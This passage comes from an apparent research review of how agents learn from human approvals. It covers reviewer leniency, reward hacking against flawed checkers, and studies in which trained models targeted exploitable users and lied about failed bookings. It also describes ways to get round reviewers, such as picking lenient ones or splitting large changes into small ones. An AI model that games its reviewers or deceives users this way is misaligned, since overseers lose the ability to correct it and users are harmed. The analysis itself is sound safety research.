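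*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both rates in the same people in a smaller experiment. The participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

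People approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Overall, 39% of actions went beyond the task, compared with 21% of approved actions and 87% of refused ones. If only 1% of all actions went beyond the task and people approved at the same rates, those shares would be 0.43% of approved actions and 9.3% of refused ones.

These approvals are more informative than the ones in the Claude Code calculation. The prompts described each action in plain language, and 18 decisions may be too few for people to get tired. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, which probably kept people more alert than one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones would. Real users are therefore probably somewhat less discerning than Yan's participants.

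The definition of a bad action also matters. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 30 of the 34 people approved the call. Only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Yan counts the call as overreach, but the people who approved it may have been paying attention and glad of the help.

The permission system may affect how lenient people are. In another group, 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Yan cautions that the rules determined which requests people saw, so the groups aren't fully comparable. Even so, a developer who changes the permission system shouldn't assume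 that any rise in approvals is due to the agent.

### What a long run of approvals can show

A single approval may be weak evidence, but an agent can collect thousands. Suppose a developer wants to know whether 1% or 10% of an agent's commands are dangerous. Based on the figures for all testers, users would approve 96.9% of the agent's commands if 1% were dangerous and 95.9% if 10% were.

If a user approves 100 commands in a row, this favours the safer agent by

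(0.9689 / 0.9594)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 to 1.

With the figures for users who have already seen 50 prompts, the evidence favours the safer agent by only 1.2 to 1. If the developer could check the commands directly and found all 100 safe, the ratio would be about 14,000 to 1.

More approvals would help only if the user's habits stayed exactly the same. The two agents' approval rates differ by about one percentage point, so a user who became slightly more lenient could make the dangerous agent look like the safe one. The calculation also treats each approval as independent evidence, but a user who doesn't understand a certain kind of dangerous command will probably approve it every time.

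A very long run of approvals would be suspicious. Someone who refuses 3% of safe commands has less than one chance in a trillion of approving 1,000 in a row, even if all of them are safe. More likely, the user has stopped reading the prompts or refuses fewer safe commands than the developer assumed, perhaps because the commands have become more routine, but the developer can't tell which from the run alone.

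An agent can use a long run of approvals to predict what the user is likely to click next, and perhaps to decide which questions annoy people. But the run isn't enough to justify more autonomy when mistakes would be serious.

The refusals are more informative than the approvals. In the comparison between the two agents, one refusal offsets about 27 approvals. But the agent also needs to know what the user refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and took a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this approach respected the earlier refusals. A refusal may apply to one command or to everything the agent is trying to do. Briefly asking the user which they meant, right after the refusal, could teach the agent more than the next hundred approvals.

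## Training experiments: drift toward the most lenient reviewer

An agent can learn about itself and its reviewers from its approval record, and developers can also use that record to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. If an approval earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0, the agent gradually shifts towards whatever its reviewers approve most often. It can win more approvals by choosing better actions or by discovering where its reviewers are lenient.

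### Three ways to drift

Suppose an agent can do each job carefully or boldly, for example by changing a live database with or without backing it up first. It has two reviewers, and one slightly prefers bold actions because they finish the job sooner.

| Reviewer | Approves careful actions | Approves bold actions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 20% |
| Lenient | 90% | 97% |

If the agent can't tell who will review an action, only the average matters. When the lenient reviewer handles a share q of the requests, the approval rate for bold actions is

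0.20(1 − q) + 0.97q,

which is higher than 90% only if q is above about 91%. Below that, training favours careful actions. Above it, training favours bold ones, even though neither reviewer has changed. As with the pooled gateway, a holiday could be enough to tip the balance.

If the agent can tell who is reviewing, it learns to be bold with the lenient reviewer and careful with the strict one. The lenient reviewer's share of requests no longer matters, because even if it is only 2%, the agent does best by being bold on all of those requests.

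Often the agent will have only a clue to which reviewer is on duty, such as the time of day. Being bold gains 7 percentage points with the lenient reviewer and loses 70 with the strict one, so it helps on average only when the odds that the lenient one is on duty are better than 10 to 1. If the two share the work equally, the clue must be more than ten times as common when the lenient reviewer is on duty as when the strict one is. If the lenient reviewer handles 80% of requests, it need only be more than 2.5 times as common.

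If the agent can choose its reviewer, it always picks the lenient one. The table assumes that the reviewers share the work equally when the agent can't choose.

| What the agent can do | What it learns | Approval rate | Share of bold actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recognise nor choose its reviewer | Always be careful | 90% | 0% |
| Recognise its reviewer | Be bold with the lenient one | 93.5% | 50% |
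| Choose its reviewer | Go to the lenient one and be bold | 97% | 100% |

The approval rate rises as the agent becomes more reckless, so on a dashboard it would seem to be improving.

The choice of reviewer matters more when there are more reviewers. If leniency follows a bell curve, the most lenient of ten reviewers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose an average reviewer approves 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, and leniency has a standard deviation of 1 on the Rasch model's scale.

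| Reviewer | Approves good actions | Approves bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Most lenient of ten | 98% | 54% |
| Average | 90% | 20% |
| Strictest of ten | 66% | 5% |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling good actions from bad ones on that scale. Just by choosing the most lenient reviewer, the agent gets more than half of its bad actions approved.

### Models that single out exploitable users

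The best-known experiment on this kind of targeting comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to please its users. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations.

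The researchers first made all the users exploitable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win good ratings from them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. It learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then mixed the two kinds of user in a therapy-like setting. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly. We would expect this if the model can tell the two kinds apart, because harming the 2% does not affect how the other 98% rate it.

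In that experiment, the users' descriptions hinted that the exploitable ones were gullible, but the model could also identify them from other clues. When half of the users were exploitable and the only visible difference was their favourite colour, the model learned to target them even faster. When all users had identical descriptions and opening messages, the model could tell which users were exploitable only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

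The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that a second model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the original model from the one trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable.

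This is an old result from a small model with simulated users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens followed it up in April 2026 with *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were exploitable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved with those users than with the rest.

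| Setting | Correlation between model size and targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something risky | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more dangerous in the other two. In the therapy setting, the instructions cast the model as a therapist and described the exploitable users as vulnerable. In the advice setting, the model had to infer who was exploitable from how much the user seemed to want validation. As the researchers made the advice setting more like the therapy one, step by step, the correlation between model size and harmful behaviour moved towards the negative values seen in the therapy setting. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit warning and at exploiting a subtle clue. For an agent, a reviewer's habits are more like a subtle clue than an explicit warning.

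Safety training offered some protection. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted exploitable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained chatbots of the same size did so much less. This is probably because the training in these experiments can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, and a safety-trained model rarely tries anything harmful. But the protection can fail. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no targeting in the first half of its training, then began targeting users more than the smaller models did, after a sharp increase that early testing would have missed.

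These models are far smaller than today's best ones. The two studies show that targeting can emerge without anyone intending it and that safety training in one setting doesn't guarantee safety in another. They can't show how often targeting happens in current agents.

### Is leniency enough?

Williams and colleagues' exploitable users rated harmful answers above good ones, so their ratings rewarded the model for causing harm. A lenient reviewer is different. Reviewer C in the running example approves 97% of everything, good or bad, and so doesn't reward bad actions more than good ones.

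But a reviewer like C also gives the agent no reason to be careful, so a small advantage from another source can determine how it acts. Suppose that the lenient reviewer approved 97% of careful actions and 97% of bold ones, and that training, to reward saving time, added a bonus for each bold action that went ahead. Any bonus would make the agent bold with the lenient reviewer. With the strict one, the bonus would have to be more than 3.5 times the reward for approval.

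*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic reviewers. Gupta and Joshi explain that if a reviewer's errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to H − F, the reviewer's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a reviewer's general readiness to approve cancels out.

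By this measure, A's signal strength is 0.70, B's is 0.18 and C's is zero. With the original mix of reviewers, about two-thirds of the useful signal comes from A. When A moves to another team and most of A's requests go to B and C, the total signal falls by almost half. The agent would then learn more slowly even as its pooled approval rate rose.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because the agent can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

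The agent also has to find the loophole before it can exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used an AI judge designed to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. A model primed to give such answers was exploiting the judge by step 150 of training. Without priming, the model gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge. A lenient reviewer may therefore do no harm for a long time, until the agent happens to try the kind of answer that the reviewer wrongly accepts.

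Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, come closest to a direct test of leniency. They used a flawed checker's scores to train a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A computer can work out exactly which features of the request affected the program's decision, so they could also measure the true quality of every explanation during training. The model started with a true score of 0.73.

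| Checker used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.87 |
| Uses out-of-date rules and scores much too low | 0.86 |
| Looks only at whether the decision is right | 0.71 |
| Makes random errors about 15% of the features | 0.66 |
| Ignores irrelevant reasons and scores too high | 0.65 |

(These are averages where there was more than one run.)

The checker with out-of-date rules was very harsh, but it ranked explanations almost correctly, so it did no measurable harm. This suggests that harshness alone does little harm in training. The checker that checked only the decision was more like C. It soon gave every attempt full marks, which left nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

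The generous checker did the most damage. It gave full marks to any explanation that listed enough relevant features, no matter how many irrelevant ones it also listed, so the model learned to list nearly everything. In one run, the checker's score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

Checkers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of misranking that reached the model. In a replication on different hardware and software, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5, but the generous checker did less than half as much damage as in the original experiment. The direction of the difference is therefore more certain than its size. Evidence on random errors is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which false approvals did slightly more damage than false refusals, while Arunkumar and colleagues cite one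 with the opposite result.

A more accurate reviewer reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of other models rejected 15–28% of the points for which a model gained credit during training, even with a strong AI reviewer. Under a weak reviewer of medical answers, the share that was wrong grew from 39% to 65%, according to Gupta and Joshi. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the strongest judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers at one stage of training, while the others accepted 76–99%.

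*LegalSim* (2025) compared strict and permissive judges in a simulation where trained agents argued court cases and could exploit procedural rules. Under the strict judge, one agent exploited the rules less and another slightly more, so strictness alone didn't reliably restrain them.

None of these experiments gave an agent several reviewers who differed only in leniency and let it work out which one was reviewing its work. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of reviewers who check agents on long tasks. Drift towards the most lenient reviewer is therefore a prediction from how training works. Each step in the reasoning has good evidence, but no experiment has shown the drift directly.

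### What preference training does with hidden groups

Developers often train models on comparisons instead of approvals. A reward model learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them, usually without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that when context is hidden, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by the average probability that people prefer each one to the others.

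In an invented example, 60% of the comparisons come from lenient reviewers and 40% from strict ones.

| Reviewers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (60%) | Act alone | Ask first | Do nothing |
| Strict (40%) | Ask first | Do nothing | Act alone |

Acting alone beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. Asking first beats acting alone 40% of the time and doing nothing 100% of the time, so its Borda count is 70%. The agent therefore learns to ask first, even though most reviewers would rather it acted alone. If more than two-thirds of reviewers are lenient, acting alone has the higher Borda count.

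Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people may gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the lenient reviewers pretend to prefer doing nothing over asking first, the count for asking first falls to 40% and the agent learns to act alone. A reviewer who is tired of permission requests might do this without thinking of it as lying.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This badly hurts the few who need them. Similarly, a strict reviewer may consider an action disastrous while a lenient one finds it slightly convenient, but each comparison counts equally. The paper proves that no method can always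 recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They tried it on data in which some people had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless, without telling the model which was which. They then tested it on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. This fell to 13% when the new model judged each response by the low end of its range. Judged this way, the new model was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

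In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) go further and look for the hidden groups. They use expectation-maximisation (EM) to sort people by their preferences and learn a separate reward model for each group. They then train the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' average scores, so each step aims to raise the score of whichever group the model currently serves worst.

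In the simulation, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different tastes. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model trained on that data beat the original model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's taste, but in only 45% of those judged by the minority's. The max-min model won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. It was trained on equal numbers from both groups, but it also did better than a model trained the ordinary way on equal numbers, which won 56% and 52%.

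With the strict and lenient reviewers from the first example, a max-min agent would always be careful, whatever the mix of reviewers, because its lowest approval rate would be 90% for careful actions and 20% for bold ones. But the rule gives great influence to whoever is hardest to please. If a third reviewer approved a random 10% of all actions, the lowest approval rate would be 10% for both careful and bold actions, and training would stop distinguishing between them.

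Like the Rasch model, the reward models also have no natural zero, so an arbitrary choice of zero can decide which group seems worst served. A developer therefore needs to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before taking the minimum.

### Who decides when a panel disagrees?

A company can also ask several reviewers about the same action and combine their verdicts. The table compares four rules for doing this with reviewers A, B and C, assuming their errors are independent. As before, 80% of actions are good; an approved action earns 1 point if it is good and loses 5 if it is bad, and a refused action earns nothing. The points don't include the cost of asking the reviewers.

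| Rule | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Points per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one approval is enough | Nearly 100% | 99% | −0.19 |
| Majority | 99% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Unanimity | 71% | 4% | 0.53 |
| Follow A alone | 75% | 5% | 0.55 |

A majority vote does little good because B and C can outvote A, the only reviewer who reliably notices bad actions. Requiring unanimity works well, but only because it gives A a veto. B and C mostly add refusals of good actions. Even with all three verdicts available, the best policy is to follow A alone, because when A approves and B refuses, the action is still good 86% of the time, and acting is the better choice whenever that chance is above 83%.

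Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found something similar when they trained models with up to five AI judges. Averaging the judges' scores worked no better than using the best single judge. They got better results by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. I would be wary of leaving out disagreements between an agent's reviewers, because they include the cases where only one reviewer knows that the door is heavy.

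The value of unanimous approval also depends on how independent the reviewers are. If a company replaced A with an exact copy of B, the three would still unanimously approve 78% of bad actions.

The rule also affects what the agent learns. With the strict and lenient reviewers from the first example, this is how often each rule would approve careful and bold actions:

| Rule | Careful | Bold | Advantage of being careful |
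|---|---|---|---|
| Either approval is enough | 99% | 97.6% | 1.4 points |
| One reviewer, chosen at random | 90% | 58.5% | 31.5 points |
| Both must approve | 81% | 19.4% | 61.6 points |

If approval from either reviewer is enough, the agent has almost no reason to be careful, and a small bonus for speed would make it bold. Requiring both approvals gives it a strong reason to be careful, but also blocks 19% of careful actions.

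### Safeguards that change what the agent can learn

Blind random assignment keeps requests comparable between reviewers and also limits what an agent can learn to exploit in training. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about them. This only works if the agent cannot tell who the reviewer is. If the reviewer asks it questions before deciding, a short conversation may reveal this, as it did with the users whose descriptions were identical.

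Random assignment also can't help if most reviewers are lenient or become lenient. Yu and colleagues found that 65% of the code reviewers whose approval rates changed noticeably had become more lenient. The researchers suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Rotation keeps any one lenient reviewer from handling too many requests, but a fixed schedule would let the agent learn when each reviewer works.

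*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tells the model who will judge it. In one experiment, the training prompts name evaluators with various political leanings, and later prompts name an unbiased evaluator that the model has never encountered. A developer could similarly tell a deployed agent that a strict reviewer will check everything. This would work only if the agent had learned to rely on what it is told about the reviewer instead of on other clues to who is really reviewing.

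Correcting for reviewers' severity helps with one kind of drift but not another. Suppose a developer measures each reviewer's approval rate on a fixed test set, half careful and half bold, and subtracts that rate from the reward. The strict reviewer approves 55% of the set and the lenient one 93.5%.

| Reviewer | Average reward for a careful action | Average reward for a bold action |
|---|---|---|
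| Strict | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Lenient | −0.035 | +0.035 |

With the correction, an agent that can choose its reviewer does best by going to the strict one and being careful. But if the company assigns the reviewer and the agent can tell who it is, the agent will still be bold with the lenient one, because subtracting the same number from the rewards for bold and careful behaviour doesn't change which is higher. The developer also has to base the correction on a fixed test set, because one based on each reviewer's recent approval rate would shift as the agent's behaviour changed.

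Outcome audits address this remaining problem because they don't depend on the reviewer's opinion. Suppose that 20% of bold actions and no careful ones do harm, and a developer checks a random 5% of approved actions. Being bold with the lenient reviewer gains 0.07 of an approval on average. To cancel this gain, the penalty for a harmful action must be about 7 times the reward for an approval. If the developer checks 10% of actions, about 4 times the reward is enough.

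In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), using audits of some responses to correct the training reduced the exploitation of a flawed checker and increased the number of correct responses in simple simulated decision problems. But occasional audits may not be enough. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a perfectly accurate checker at every tenth training step only delayed the damage in the milder cases. Preventing a complete collapse required the accurate checker at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick. Audits can also miss harm that takes months to appear, and they can't show whether the refused actions would have gone well.

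### Promotion by a human, demotion by rule

Besides safeguarding what the agent learns, a company can limit what it may do with that learning. In Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice, an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill, so being trusted with routine edits doesn't entitle it to change databases. For each skill, it begins by only observing, then produces drafts in isolation, then proposes work that a human must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

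A human has to authorise a promotion, but demotion is automatic. It can be triggered by a high correction rate or by requests that look too different from those the agent has handled before. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the criteria again and get a new authorisation.

This asymmetry makes sense, because a needless demotion wastes some time, while a mistaken promotion may cause harm that nobody can undo. But the correction rate depends on who is reviewing, so the agent may earn a promotion just because C is filling in for A. If A then returns, the rate jumps back up and the system demotes the agent, although the agent is no worse than before. That error at least puts the agent back under the reviewer who notices its bad actions. It is more dangerous if A never returns, because then nothing triggers a demotion.

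The human who approves promotions should therefore see each reviewer's results separately, and shouldn't be the lenient reviewer. Weber and Taneja's trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model to judge the quality of written advice. The promotion and demotion rules are a sensible design, but they still need evidence because the trial didn't test whether they keep an agent safe.

### The cost of siding with the strictest reviewer

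Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers who have to choose err towards checkers that score too low. An agent could likewise guard against lenient reviewers by following the strictest one, but it would then miss out on more good actions. In the example of ten reviewers, the strictest refuses 34% of good actions and the average one refuses 10%. Whether following the strictest reviewer is worthwhile depends on how good the agent is and how much harm a bad action does.

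| Chance that the agent's action is good | The strictest reviewer is better than the average one if a bad action costs more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.5 times what a good one earns |
| 95% | 31 times |
| 99% | 160 times |

An agent should probably side with the strictest reviewer before deleting a production database, even if the agent is right 99% of the time. For routine edits that anyone can reverse, the same caution would mostly block good work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested ways of presenting an agent's actions for approval and found that a conservative automatic gate also stopped some legitimate work, especially when its records were incomplete. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence, which helps them tell safe actions from unsafe ones rather than making them stricter.

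The strictest reviewer may also be strict for a bad reason. As the radiologists showed, people sometimes refuse more because they can't tell good cases from bad ones. An agent can also learn to get around a strict reviewer. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because its checker wrongly rejected answers in English. An agent whose reviewer refuses every large change might learn to split a large change into small ones that each look harmless.
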